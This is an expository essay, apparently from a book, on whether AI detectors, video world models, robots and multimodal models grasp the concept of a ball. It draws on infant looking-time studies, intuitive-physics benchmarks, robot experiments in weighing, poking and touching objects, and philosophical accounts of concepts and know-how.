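Nobody can see in a photograph that a ball is hollow, so it would be unfair to expect a detector to. But a series of boxes does contain evidence, because after half a second on the ramp, the solid ball has rolled about 15 centimetres and the hollow one about 13. A program with the formula could use those distances to work out which ball was which and when each would reach the bottom. The detector provides the measurements but has no formula to apply to them. In B-Human's robots, the separate friction model supplies the formula.

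### Expecting, believing and calculating

There are several ways to know how a ball behaves. A goalkeeper who moves her hands to where a bouncing ball will come up has an implicit expectation, which shows in what she prepares for and what surprises her, though she may be unable to put it into words. A spectator who says that the second bounce will be lower than the first has an explicit belief, which he can give as a reason or withdraw if someone corrects him. A physics student who can use the bounce formula has mastered a law and can apply it to cases that are new to her. For example, because the formula doesn't contain *g*, she can work out that the ball would rise to the same fractions of its starting height on the Moon if it kept the same share of its speed at each bounce.

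Having one of these doesn't guarantee having the others. A student who can derive the formula may be bad at saving shots, and most goalkeepers couldn't derive it. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports that the multimodal model Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100% on classical mechanics problems that required reading diagrams. That is good evidence that the model can apply stated laws, but not that it would notice a ball passing through a brick in a video.

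Epoch AI's Visual Physics Comprehension Test (*VPCT*) comes closer to everyday prediction. In each of its 100 problems, the test-taker sees a ball, several ramps and some buckets, and has to predict which bucket the ball will land in. Three volunteers each got every problem right, presumably without calculating anything.

### Babies and impossible events

Babies can't state beliefs or solve equations, so psychologists usually study what they expect with a method called violation of expectation. An experimenter shows a baby two events that are alike except that one is physically impossible, and measures how long the baby looks at each. If babies look longer at the impossible event, the experimenter infers that it surprised them because they expected something else.

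In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used the method with five-month-olds, who watched a screen swing backwards like a drawbridge towards a box. Sometimes the screen stopped at the box, and sometimes it swung all the way down through the space where the box should have been. The babies looked longer when it swung all the way down.

In 1992, Spelke and colleagues reported an experiment in which four-month-olds watched a ball fall behind a screen. When the researchers removed the screen, the ball lay either on a shelf or on the floor beneath it. The infants looked longer at the ball on the floor, as we would predict if they expected the shelf to stop it.

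Babies may also look longer at something because it moves more or is less familiar. Experimenters therefore begin by showing ordinary events repeatedly, which reduces these effects but doesn't remove them. The choice of measure matters too. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) cites one experiment in which total looking time hid a reaction that was clear from where in the scene the babies looked, and another in which pupil size revealed changes over time that an average would have hidden.

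Even if the babies expected the shelf to stop the ball, they may not have had an explicit belief about it. Bruce Hood, Susan Carey and Sandeep Prasada found in 2000 that two-year-olds searching for a dropped ball failed to take account of a solid surface in its path. It would be odd if children knew this at four months and forgot it by two years. More likely, the babies had an expectation that affected where they looked, and the older children still couldn't use it to decide where to search.

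### Measuring surprise in a video model

Researchers have adapted the method to programs that learn from video, measuring prediction error instead of looking time. V-JEPA, a model from Meta, learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. One part of the model, the encoder, turns video into lists of numbers, and another part predicts the numbers for the hidden portion rather than its pixels. To measure prediction error, or "surprise", researchers calculate the distance between the numbers the model predicts for the next few frames and the numbers the encoder produces from the actual frames. The model passes a trial if the impossible video produces more error than the matching possible one, so guessing would give 50%.

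*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA on three sets of such videos. The model scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, and on a separate part of IntPhys it did at least as well as people. Untrained copies of the network scored close to 50%, so V-JEPA must have learned something from its training videos. A model that predicts pixels and two multimodal language models did little better than the untrained copies. On GRASP, a smaller version of V-JEPA scored 98.1% for support, such as whether an object falls when nothing holds it up, but showed no significant gain over untrained networks for solidity or collisions, which are a large part of how balls behave.

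Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, then made a harder test with realistic scenes and moving cameras. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. There are four versions:

- with a brick in the way, the ball hits it and changes course (possible);
- with a brick in the way, the ball carries straight on through it (impossible);
- with no brick, the ball carries straight on (possible);
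- with no brick, the ball changes course as if it had hit something (impossible).

Each path is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed just by preferring one kind of movement. The best model, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, and people scored 96.4%. The people watched ten ordinary videos before rating others for plausibility, and Bordes and colleagues took the majority verdict of three raters. They reported each model's best result from several runs, so the comparison, if anything, favored the models.

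The high scores on the original IntPhys were probably due partly to a shortcut in the way its videos were rendered. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) presents a rebuilt version without the shortcut. On that version, the paper's own model, AVJ-WM, scored 70.8%, about level with the best of the other models tested, including V-JEPA 2. Bordes and colleagues had reported 87.2% for a version of V-JEPA 2 on the original videos.

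Villar-Corrales and colleagues also built a new set of tests, IntPhys-X, in which a model has to match video with sound. In one of the simpler tests, for example, the model must pair the sound of drum strikes with either a video of two strikes or a video of three. On the simpler tests, their JEP-AV model averaged 65.5%, Google's multimodal model Gemini-4 Argon 65.3%, and people 94.8%.

The hardest test, 3-Cups, resembles the fairground game in which a ball sits under one of several cups. A model first gets examples that pair each movement of the cups with an unfamiliar sound. It then gets only a sequence of sounds and must choose which of two pictures shows the result. The order of the movements matters, so counting the sounds doesn't help. No model did better than chance.

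| Test | System | Score (guessing: 50%) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2 | V-JEPA 2, 2025 | 57.5% | 96.4% |
| IntPhys-X, simpler tests | JEP-AV, 2026 | 65.5% | 94.8% |
| 3-Cups | Best model, 2026 | about 51% | 84.4% |

3-Cups tests whether a system can keep track of a hidden ball through several moves. The test also requires learning a code of sounds and applying it step by step, so a system could fail it and still expect a hidden ball to stay where it is. People, too, find 3-Cups harder than IntPhys 2.

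### Surprise that follows the motion

A model can have a high prediction error for reasons that have little to do with physics. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 with simulated videos much like Spelke's falling-ball experiment. In each video, a sphere falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops there or keeps falling.

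| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible | impossible |
| Opening | impossible | possible |

If prediction error were higher for impossible events, it would be higher for falling in the first row, where there was a platform, and for stopping in the second, where there was an opening. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both rows. Researchers who had tested only the opening would have concluded that the model expects unsupported things to fall. The results with the platform show that its error depended on the sphere's motion, whether or not anything was there to stop it. The babies Spelke tested did the opposite, looking longer when the ball had apparently kept falling through the shelf.

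Hristov and colleagues also tried to sort possible from impossible videos with a single cut-off, which they had set using other scenes. It was right for 80.7% of the videos with the opening but only 27.1% of those with the platform, and it classified every video in which a sphere came to rest properly on the platform as impossible.

To test whether the extra error appears where the impossible event happens, Xu and Cai marked the patches of each video that showed the violation and counted only the error there. For a V-JEPA model trained on footage from cameras worn by young children, accuracy on one property, continuity of motion, fell from about 80% to 54%. For a larger model trained on more varied video, it rose from about 68% to 73%. So the overall score sometimes overstated and sometimes understated what a model had learned.

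A model might also contain information that its prediction error doesn't reveal. Researchers look for it by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal numbers. Hristov and colleagues used a probe on V-JEPA 2 to tell possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2, and it was right about 58% of the time. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies between roughly 55% and 68% for several video generators and encoders. These results are weak support for crediting the models with implicit physical information. A successful probe also shows only that the information is there, and the model may never use it in its predictions.

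### Copying the nearest example

Video generators produce the next frames as pictures, so researchers can compare the generators' predictions directly with what should happen. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained generators from scratch on videos of simulated balls that obeyed simple physical laws. In the easiest case, a ball moved sideways at constant speed. The generator received three frames, enough to work out the speed, and had to continue the video.

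For speeds and sizes within the range of the training videos, the best generator's average error in the ball's speed was 0.012, close to the error of 0.010 from measuring the speed in a perfect video. Outside that range, the error was 0.427. Neither a larger network nor training on 3 million videos instead of 30,000 reliably reduced it. A generator that had learned that a ball keeps its speed should do no worse with a slower ball.

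Kang and colleagues ran further experiments to find out what the generators had learned instead. They trained one on fast balls moving in both directions, then gave it a slow ball moving to the right. Sometimes the ball turned round and went left. The generator seemed to be matching the new video to a similar one from training, and the closest match was apparently sometimes a fast ball moving left. Another generator, trained only on very slow and very fast balls, tended to make balls of medium speed speed up or slow down towards one of those speeds.

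Kang and colleagues also tested which similarities mattered most. They trained one generator on videos of red balls and blue squares, then gave it three frames of a blue ball. In the video it generated, the ball turned into a blue square. Red squares likewise turned into red balls, without exception in 1,400 tests. Comparing properties in pairs showed that colour took priority over size, size over speed, and speed over shape. The generators relied on colour without anyone having chosen it, unlike the AIBO robots, whose engineers had.

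The results for new combinations were better. Kang and colleagues trained generators on scenes where several objects fell and collided, varying the number of combinations of objects, and tested them on combinations they had never seen. People judged 67% of the resulting videos physically abnormal when the generator had trained on 6 combinations, but only 10% when it had trained on 60. A system trained on enough varied examples might seldom meet a ball unlike all the others. Its predictions would then be good in practice even though it hadn't learned a law, which may also be true of many goalkeepers.

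These small networks had seen only simple shapes. Commercial generators are far more capable. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) notes that Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs with realistic gravity and deforming when it hits a step. But many different bounces would look realistic, and only one would match what that ball would do on those stairs.

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu et al., 2026) tested 11 recent generators on this difference. It used 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures in which a tiny change reverses the outcome, such as a box a few millimetres before or past the point where it would fall off a table. To pass a pair, a generator had to show the right outcome for both pictures. Guessing each outcome independently would pass 25% of pairs, while showing the same outcome for both pictures would always fail. The best generator, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged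 18.3%. The comparison with guessing is slightly harsh because unclear videos counted as wrong.

When they stated the correct outcome in the prompt, the best score rose to 73.7%, so the generators could usually draw the right outcome but couldn't predict it. The pictures contained the information needed, since a program that measured distances in them came close to finding the true tipping points. A multimodal model that answered in words also did better than the video generators. It changed its answer for 61% of the small shifts that altered the outcome and only 15% of equally small shifts that didn't, whereas the video generators changed their predictions about equally often in both cases. As the survey *World Models* (2026) explains, video generators in general capture regularities that go with physical behaviour, but nothing makes them obey physical laws.

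### The arm and the object

Robots need to predict what will happen if they act. A world model is a learned model that predicts what comes next, often given an action, and a robot could use one to try out a grasp before making it. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks such predictions against recordings of real robots and human hands. The model receives the first picture and the exact movements that followed, and generates a video of the result. The tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers.

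About 40% of the attempts in the recordings made with human operators fail, so a model that always shows success does badly. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows a successful grasp.

One of the scores measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the positions of things in the generated video match their real positions. Over the first 30 seconds on one robot, the model Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the robot's arm but only 45.4 for the object it was handling. Another model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. All seven models in the study did worse on the object than on the arm or hand.

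The second score is better evidence of physical knowledge because the fruit's motion is harder to predict than the arm's. The input already specifies how the arm moves, so the model mostly has to draw it in the right place. The model has to work out how the fruit will move from where the gripper touches it and what happens when things touch. The second score isn't the percentage of outcomes the model got right. Duan and colleagues score outcomes separately, and on the same robot the best model, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 72.5 over the first 30 seconds and 60.3 over whole recordings of about two minutes. Fruit picking, the task most like picking up a ball, was generally the hardest.

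One possible explanation is that these models learn mainly by watching. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that visual data alone may not be enough. Children watch too, but they also learn about weight and rolling by touching and pushing things.

### Someone who has never seen a ball bounce

A woman who grew up with balls of tightly packed cloth could roll, throw and catch them all her life without ever seeing a ball bounce. Perhaps she lacks part of the concept of a ball, or perhaps she has the concept and is missing a fact.

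If someone has told her that rubber balls bounce, she has an explicit belief without the implicit expectation. She would say that the ball will bounce, but put her hands in the wrong place to catch it. Few people would conclude from this that she lacks the concept of a ball. It is harder to decide whether she has the concept if she has no idea that any ball bounces.

There is a good argument that even then she is only missing a fact. Suppose a neighbour holds up a rubber ball and says it will come back up if he drops it, and she says it won't. They could hardly disagree about what the ball will do if she weren't thinking about balls at all. When it bounces, she can add a new fact to what she already knew about balls. Something like this happened in the sixteenth century, when Spanish writers described with amazement how high the rubber balls of the Americas bounced. Their own balls bounced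 much less, but they recognised the new ones as balls.

If having the concept of a ball required knowing how balls behave, it would also be hard to say how much a person had to know. Hardly anyone knows that a hollow ball rolls down a slope more slowly than a solid one, and people who don't know it still have the concept.

But suppose the woman knows less and less. She doesn't expect balls to roll, to fall when she lets go of them, to stop at a wall, or to still be there when they go behind a chair. She would then seem to be thinking only of a round appearance, though if each of these were just one more fact about balls, she could be ignorant of them all and still have the concept. Brandom's inferential standard explains why she seems to lack it, because on his view having a concept involves knowing some of what follows when it applies. She also couldn't understand why anyone would use balls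 in games, which depend on the balls rolling or flying.

This argument shows that she needs some physical knowledge, but not that she needs any particular piece of it, just as a football team needs players but can play without any one of them. We would need a further reason to think that bouncing is essential, and cannonballs and snowballs are reasons to think that it isn't.

Some of the missing expectations seem more important than others. Solid objects in general continue to exist when hidden and don't pass through walls. Someone who expected neither would have trouble thinking of anything, including a ball, as a solid object. Only some balls bounce. Rolling is somewhere in between, and there may be no right answer about whether it belongs to the concept of a ball. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that there is no sharp line between the meaning of a word and what people merely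 believe about the things it stands for.

The woman with the cloth balls therefore has the concept, and she would learn the rest from a rubber ball in a few seconds. A detector lacks much more. If a ball rolled through a brick, the detector would draw boxes around it on both sides as usual.

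## Learning about balls by handling them

Some of what a detector lacks isn't in its pictures. A football filled with sand looks like any other football, but anyone who kicks it will feel the difference. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), which compares robots' senses with the brain's, vision covers an object's visible surfaces, while touch provides information about its hidden back, weight, texture, slipperiness and softness.

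Weight and softness describe how an object responds to force, so they become apparent only when something applies a force. Different forces reveal different properties. Lifting won't distinguish a solid ball from a hollow one of the same size and weight, for instance, but rolling them down a ramp will.

People often judge a ball without handling it. Most of us can guess the weight of a football from across a park, but only because we already know what footballs usually weigh. We would guess wrong if the ball were filled with sand.

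### What an object lets you do

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordances" for the things an object allows a particular creature to do with it. *Rock and roll*, a thesis chapter about an MIT robot named Cog, gives the example of a leaf that can hold up an ant but not an elephant. Similarly, an adult can throw a medicine ball but a toddler can't. An affordance exists whether or not the creature notices it, so the chapter distinguishes what a creature can do with an object from what it thinks is possible.

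Being easy to lift is an affordance because it depends on the lifter's strength, whereas a ball's mass is not one because it's the same whoever picks the ball up.

Gibson also thought that creatures perceive affordances directly, without inferring them. *Rock and roll* sets this idea aside as not very helpful for robotics. That seems fair, since an engineer has to give the robot some way to get from a camera image to "this will roll", whether or not we call it inference.

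### Ripley weighs things

Deb Roy, of MIT's Media Lab, wanted to give a robot's words meanings by connecting them to what the robot senses and does. *Conversational Robots*, by Roy, Hsiao and Mavridis, describes an early attempt from around 2003. Their robot, Ripley, is an arm with cameras beside its gripper. When someone puts an object in the gripper, Ripley holds it tightly, then lifts and lowers it three times while sensors measure the force at each joint.

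People handed Ripley objects of various masses and labelled them "very light", "light", "heavy" or "very heavy". A simple classifier then learned to pick the most probable label for a set of forces, using Bayes' rule:

*P*(label | forces) ∝ *P*(forces | label) · *P*(label)

To judge whether an object is "hard" or "soft", Ripley squeezes it and measures how the pressure on its fingertips changes as the grip closes. Roy and colleagues call weight and softness affordances. But people supplied the labels, so Ripley's "heavy" covers what its trainers called heavy, which may not be what Ripley has trouble lifting.

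In Roy and colleagues' design for understanding speech, "heavy" is a short program that checks whether the robot, Ripley, already has a weight for the object and, if not, can make Ripley weigh it. A ball detector has no comparable way to check whether its label fits. However, Roy and colleagues hadn't yet built the part that understands language, and had only sketched how Ripley would handle a request such as "Touch the heavy blue thing that was on my left."

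Ripley can't interpret "was" or "my left" from the current camera image alone, so it keeps a simulated copy of the tabletop in a physics program. The program adds an object to the copy once the camera has detected a stable patch of colour for long enough, and keeps it there when Ripley looks away. The program can also draw the scene from where the person is sitting to work out which side is that person's left.

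So a ball that rolls out of view stays in Ripley's copy. Ripley's programmers wrote in the rule that objects persist, along with Newton's laws of motion, and Ripley didn't discover that rule itself.

Roy and colleagues claim that the meaning of "ball" includes both how balls look and "predictive models of how balls behave". Harnad's account of how names connect to the world dealt mainly with appearance. Adding behaviour seems right if having the concept requires some physical knowledge of balls, although the claim leaves out the use of balls in play. Ripley gives the claim little support, because its simulated tabletop represents every object as a sphere of one fixed size. A simulated cube would therefore roll as easily as a simulated ball.

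### An object as a bundle of expectations

Roy's group later built Trisk, an arm with a three-fingered hand. *Object Schemas for Responsive Robotic Language Use* (Hsiao, Vosoughi and colleagues, 2008) describes its software, which keeps an "object schema" for each thing on the table. A schema is a bundle of processes aimed at one object, along with their expected results. One process tracks a patch of colour from frame to frame and predicts that it will be near its last position. Another predicts forces on the fingers if the hand moves there. Hsiao and colleagues write that, from the robot's point of view, a physical object is nothing more than these processes and their expected results.

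In one example, someone asks Trisk to group a green block and a red apple. Trisk could move either one, and it starts reaching for the apple. The person adds, "The red apple is heavy." Trisk keeps statistics on its attempts to move things, and these show a low chance of success with heavy objects, so it moves the block instead. If it had failed to lift the block four times in a row, those failures would have outweighed its statistics on heavy objects, and it would have gone back to the apple.

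In Trisk's planning, "heavy" counts against lifting, the information can come from another speaker, and later evidence can outweigh it. These are a small part of what Brandom requires of someone who has a concept. Trisk's "heavy" is also closer to an affordance than Ripley's, because its effect on planning depends on what Trisk's own hand has managed to lift. But the system was fragile. Hsiao and colleagues sometimes manually chose which attempts to count, and sensor noise could create schemas for objects that weren't there, which often disrupted the robot's plans.

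### Poking a ball

Before a robot can learn how a ball rolls, it has to work out where the ball ends and the table begins. Fitzpatrick and Metta's *Grounding vision through experimental manipulation* shows a cube that is nearly the same colour as the table it sits on, with one edge lined up with the table's edge. A person might use the cube's shadow to tell that it is a separate object, but could still be wrong, because the cube might be glued to the table.

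Fitzpatrick and Metta's robot, Cog, works out what counts as one object by sweeping its arm across the table. When the arm hits something, movement in the camera image suddenly spreads well beyond the arm, and the program treats whatever moves together as one object. This definition is vague for liquids and floppy heaps, which Fitzpatrick and Metta consider an advantage because our ordinary idea of an object is vague there too.

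Cog then poked a bottle, a toy car, a cube and a ball about 100 times each, in four ways: pulling in, pushing away, tapping from the side and slapping backwards. After each poke, the program tracked the object for about a dozen frames and compared the direction it moved with the long axis of its outline. The second column measures how clear that axis was.

| Object | Clarity of axis | Direction of movement |
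|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.13 | mostly at right angles to the axis |
| Toy car | 0.07 | mostly along the axis |
| Cube | 0.03 | no preference |
| Ball | 0.02 | no preference |

When someone later put one of these objects in front of Cog, the robot recognised it, estimated which way it was pointing and chose a poke to make it roll. Cog made 15 mistakes in 100 trials. *Rock and roll* attributes 12 of them to poor control of the arm and 3 to misjudging the object's position or orientation.

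Cog discovered something about the car and the bottle, since either could have rolled the other way. The result for the ball is less informative. A round outline has no long axis, so the axis the program calculated was more or less arbitrary, and the ball's movements would have looked scattered whichever way it rolled. The directions also don't distinguish the ball, which rolls, from the cube, which slides, though the distance each travelled probably would. Cog recognised the objects by colour, so if someone had painted the ball like the bottle, Cog would presumably have poked it as if it were a bottle.

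### A hand with no camera

A robot can also learn about objects without seeing them. In *Learning Awareness Models* (2018), Amos, Dinh, Nando de Freitas and colleagues, mostly from DeepMind, simulated a hand with 13 motors and no camera. Its 132 sensor readings covered joint angles, forces, fingertip acceleration and pressure on the skin. In each episode, the hand closed around an object beneath it and let go three times. The object was a box, a cylinder or an ellipsoid (a stretched or squashed ball) of random size and orientation.

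A neural network learned to predict the hand's future sensations from its past sensations *x* and the motor commands *u*:

*p*(*x*ₜ₊₁, …, *x*ₜ₊ₖ | *u*₁, …, *u*ₜ₊ₖ₋₁, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

The network kept a running summary of the episode as a list of numbers. One part of the network updated the summary after each command, another corrected it when the real sensations arrived, and a third used it to make predictions. The training data contained no shape labels. But fingers stop in different places when they close on a box than when they close on an ellipsoid, so a network that retains information about the shape will predict the next grasp better.

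After training the network, Amos and colleagues froze it and trained a probe to read the object's shape from the summary. The probe could still do this while the hand was open and touching nothing. A program that used only the current sensor readings did worse at those moments, so the network must have kept information from earlier grasps.

They call this "awareness", but define the word narrowly, as information in the model about things its sensors don't measure. Their planning experiments are better evidence than the probe that this information affects the model's predictions. A planner searched for movements that the model predicted would produce a chosen result:

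- To get as much fingertip pressure as possible, the hand usually squeezed the object, although it often clenched its fist against its own palm instead.
- To make its future sensations as unpredictable as possible, it played with the object.
- To make them as predictable as possible, it pulled away from the object.

Amos and colleagues then used a real robotic hand to grasp a foam wedge on a turntable, recording 1,140 trials over two days. A probe could decode the wedge's orientation from the network's summary.

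The same approach works with a ball. In AIhub's *Manipulation by feel* (2019), a robot rolls a ball along a chosen path using a model that predicts the images from its touch sensor. In *Active Tactile Exploration for Rigid Body Pose and Shape Estimation*, Gordon, Baraki and colleagues (2026) recovered the shape and position of flat-sided objects from less than ten seconds of touch data. Their robot learned faster when it chose touches that were likely to be informative than when it touched at random.

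### Measuring instead of guessing

Current robots can weigh things as part of a larger task. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhysCaP*, describe an arm that has to find the one empty drinks can among four, or the one ripe avocado. The arm lifts an object by 15 centimetres and compares the turning force on its joints with the force when its gripper is empty. For a single joint that holds a mass *m* at a horizontal distance *L*, the difference is

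Δ*τ* = *m* · *g* · *L*

so *m* = Δ*τ* / (*gL*). A football of 0.43 kilograms, half a metre from the joint, adds about 2.1 newton metres. To measure stiffness, the gripper squeezes and divides the increase in force by how much further its fingers have closed.

On five objects between 13 and 963 grams, the arm's method was wrong by 38 grams on average. A multimodal model that judged from a photograph was wrong by about 152 grams. That error is too large for the task with the cans, where the lightest full can weighed only 193 grams more than the empty one. Even the arm's method could easily confuse a table-tennis ball with a golf ball, which weigh about 3 and 46 grams.

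Lin, Chen and colleagues also gave the multimodal model the raw joint readings, from which the mass can be calculated. Its average error was 193 grams with the readings and the photograph, and about 135 grams when it also had the object's name. Neither was a significant improvement on the photograph alone. Handling an object therefore helps a system learn its mass only if the system can interpret the readings.

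Prior knowledge can reduce how much handling a robot needs to do. PhysCaP's software inferred that an unopened can was unlikely to be empty, so the arm weighed only the two open ones. Likewise, it squeezed the dark avocados but not the green ones. In a simulated version with four cups that looked alike, it found the empty one in 78% of trials. Three systems that turn images and instructions straight into movements succeeded in 0%, 4% and 23% of trials. Picking a cup at random would succeed 25% of the time.

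A rough measurement is sometimes enough for a robot to decide what to do. When the robot in *Nudge Before You Push* (2026) meets a box of unknown mass on its patrol route, it pushes the box 4 to 7 centimetres to estimate the mass. If the estimate is at most 3 kilograms, the robot clears the box out of the way. Otherwise, it goes round.

### Trapping a football blind

ARTEMIS and the other soccer robots described so far find the ball with a camera. In *Blind Dexterity*, Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to trap a football under its foot without cameras or touch sensors. The robot's only sensors measure its balance and the angle and speed of each joint.

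These are enough because each motor behaves rather like a spring that pulls its joint towards a commanded angle. If the foot meets a ball, the joint falls short of that angle, and the size of the gap shows how hard something is pushing back:

force at the joint ≈ *K*ₚ · (commanded angle − actual angle) − *K*_d · (joint speed)

where *K*ₚ and *K*_d are fixed settings of the motor. The policy, which is the program that turns sensor readings into movements, receives the last tenth of a second of commands and readings. In simulation, the ball started at a random place in an area of 30 by 40 centimetres, and a trial counted as a success if the foot touched the ball for more than a second in total. The table gives averages over five training runs.

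| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Receives the ball's position | 99.8% |
| Blind, imitates the policy above | 31.2% |
| Blind, learns by trial and error | 92.9% |
| Blind, trial and error, also receives an estimate of the ball's position | 86.5% |

The policies that learned by trial and error usually swept one foot across the area while wiggling the ankle, then turned towards the ball when they hit it. In one trial the foot repeatedly tapped the ball from above, which kept it from rolling away. The imitator just put its foot down near the middle of the area. It had no searching to copy, because its teacher already had the ball's position and never needed to search.

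To find out what information was available, Bhatt and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the ball's position from the same tenth of a second of readings. In one trial, its error fell to about 2 centimetres after the foot touched the ball. But this network took the policy's inputs, whereas Amos and colleagues' probe used the model's internal summary. The result therefore shows that the ball's position can be estimated from the readings, but doesn't show that the policy estimates it. A policy could trap balls with a set of reactions, such as "if the ankle meets resistance on the left, turn left".

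With such a short memory, the policy also can't track a ball it touched a second ago, except to the extent that the robot's posture still reflects it. This robot has nothing like Ripley's simulated copy, where a hidden ball persists. Bhatt and colleagues don't claim that their estimator recognises balls as a category or would work with other shapes. They tested the real robot only in demonstrations, so the success rates are for simulated footballs.

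### Does the learner have to act?

Fitzpatrick and Metta quote George Berkeley, who wrote in the eighteenth century that "objects can only be known by touch". They defend the weaker claim that even a robot with no sense of touch can remove much of the ambiguity of vision by acting on objects. The robot Cog is evidence for this claim, since it detected its own collisions by camera.

The strongest claim is that nobody can know anything about objects without acting on them. The babies who seemed to expect a shelf to stop a falling ball pose a problem for this claim. They were four months old, roughly the age at which reaching becomes more consistent, according to Fitzpatrick and Metta, so they can't have had much practice at handling balls. Video models have also learned some physical regularities from video alone, and robots can use such models to plan. *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots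 a Visual Imagination* (John, 2026) describes a system in which a robot uses video to preview its actions.

A better argument for acting is that a robot can test what its recordings don't show. Suppose a camera in a gym records people kicking footballs and carrying medicine balls, but never kicking a medicine ball. A program that learns from the recordings can't tell whether medicine balls stay put because they are heavy or because nobody kicks them. A robot could find out with a single kick, but more hours of the same recordings wouldn't help because they would still show nobody kicking a medicine ball.

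If a visitor kicked a medicine ball in front of the camera, the recording would contain the same evidence as the learner's own kick. Cog's program could pick out an object when a person poked it, as long as the camera was pointing at the object. In Amos and colleagues' first experiment, the network came to encode shape even though the hand followed a fixed script that the network couldn't influence. When the model chose movements whose results it couldn't predict, it retained the shape better while the hand was open. Choosing its own experiments therefore seems to help a learner but doesn't seem to be necessary.

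The advantage can be large. A learner that only watches depends on other people happening to take informative actions, and experts often don't, as the football imitator shows. Acting also lets a learner keep testing a possible fake, as Achille and Soatto's active learner does.

Affordances are harder to learn by watching, because they depend on the creature. I can't tell much about whether I could pick up a medicine ball from seeing a weightlifter do it, unless I know how our strength compares, and I learn that mostly by lifting things. Watching becomes more useful once a learner has some experience of its own. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching robots to feel what they see through tactile prediction*, trained a robot hand to predict the pressure on 1,140 sensors from camera images alone, and extended the method to predict how the robot would respond to a touch it had only seen a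 person make. A detector on a wall can't lift anything, so it has no lifting affordances of its own to learn, though it could in principle learn what people can lift.

### Is it only know-how?

In 1949, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is the case. A person can know how to swim without being able to state any truths about swimming, or memorise a book about swimming and still not know how to swim. The football-trapping robot looks like a good example of knowing how without knowing that. It traps the ball reliably in simulation but has no way to report where the ball is.

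Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that in 2001. On their view, someone who knows how to trap a ball knows that a particular way of moving is a way to trap one. The person must know this truth in a practical form, so reading it in a book isn't enough. If that is right, a robot that knew how to trap a ball would know at least one truth about balls. But we could then doubt that a robot knows how to trap a ball just because it traps one.

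It may be more useful to ask whether the same information can serve different purposes. The trapping policy uses its information about the ball only for trapping, so engineers would have to train or build something more for the robot to kick the ball or say which side it was on. The model that Amos and colleagues trained is more versatile, because one set of predictions could guide squeezing, playing with and avoiding an object. Trisk could also use a spoken remark about weight to choose which object to lift. A goalkeeper can use what she learns from handling a ball much more widely. If it is soft, that can affect how she throws it, and she can also tell the referee that it needs air.

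Knowing what an object is also helps people grasp it. Fitzpatrick and Metta stress that the brain's pathway for controlling action interacts with its pathway for recognising objects, though the two are commonly described as separate. Some brain-damaged patients couldn't grasp a plain object such as a cylinder, but shaped their hand correctly for a familiar one such as a lipstick. The trapping robot has no object recognition to help it. If someone swapped the football for a melon of about the same size and weight, the robot would probably trap the melon too, and that wouldn't be a mistake by any measure used in its training.

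## Models that detect balls and answer questions about them

If someone shows a current multimodal model a photograph of a casual football game and asks where the ball is, the model can reply with the coordinates of a box around it. The same model also gives sensible answers when asked whether the ball is safe for a three-month-old, or how it would behave if it were full of sand. Brooks said the captioning programs of 2017 could not answer questions of this kind.

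When a person finds a ball, predicts where it will roll and explains what it is for, we assume that they use one concept for all three. The model may have a similar shared concept, or it may have separate skills that happen to run on the same computer.

### How a picture and a question meet

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector, a long list of numbers. It learns by predicting the next token in a text. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so "ball" is closer to "bat" than to "mortgage". Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that models which also take in pictures put the vectors for pictures and text in a single space, where a picture of a ball lies near captions about balls.

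One way to create such a space is to train on photographs paired with captions, as CLIP's makers did. The program scores how well the picture's vector matches the vector of each caption in a batch, then turns the scores *s* into probabilities:

*P*(caption *i* | picture) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Suppose a picture of a football scores 4 with "a ball on the grass", 2 with "an orange in a bowl" and 1 with "a sleeping dog". The right caption then gets a probability of e^4 / (e^4 + e^2 + e^1), or about 84%, and training adjusts the weights to raise that probability.

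A model that answers questions about pictures usually cuts the picture into small squares and turns each one into a vector of the same length as its vectors for words. The network then processes the vectors for the squares and the question as one sequence and produces its answer token by token. If it is asked to locate a ball, it gives the box around the ball as part of that answer. Google's Gemini models, for instance, describe a box with four whole numbers between 0 and 1,000. Some robot controllers are multimodal models that engineers have trained to produce movements as well as words.

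A model can therefore use the same vectors to mark the ball, describe it and reach for it. This makes a shared representation of balls possible but doesn't guarantee one. Pictures and words get similar vectors because they occur together, but the word "ball" also occurs with pictures of grass and goalposts. A large network is also large enough to learn separate routes from the same input to different kinds of answer.

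### Good definitions and bad examples

The 2026 results vary widely. Gemini 3.0 Pro solved every mechanics problem that included a diagram, but the newer Gemini-4 Argon did far worse than people at matching videos with sounds. Three robot controllers found an empty cup among four no more often than by chance.

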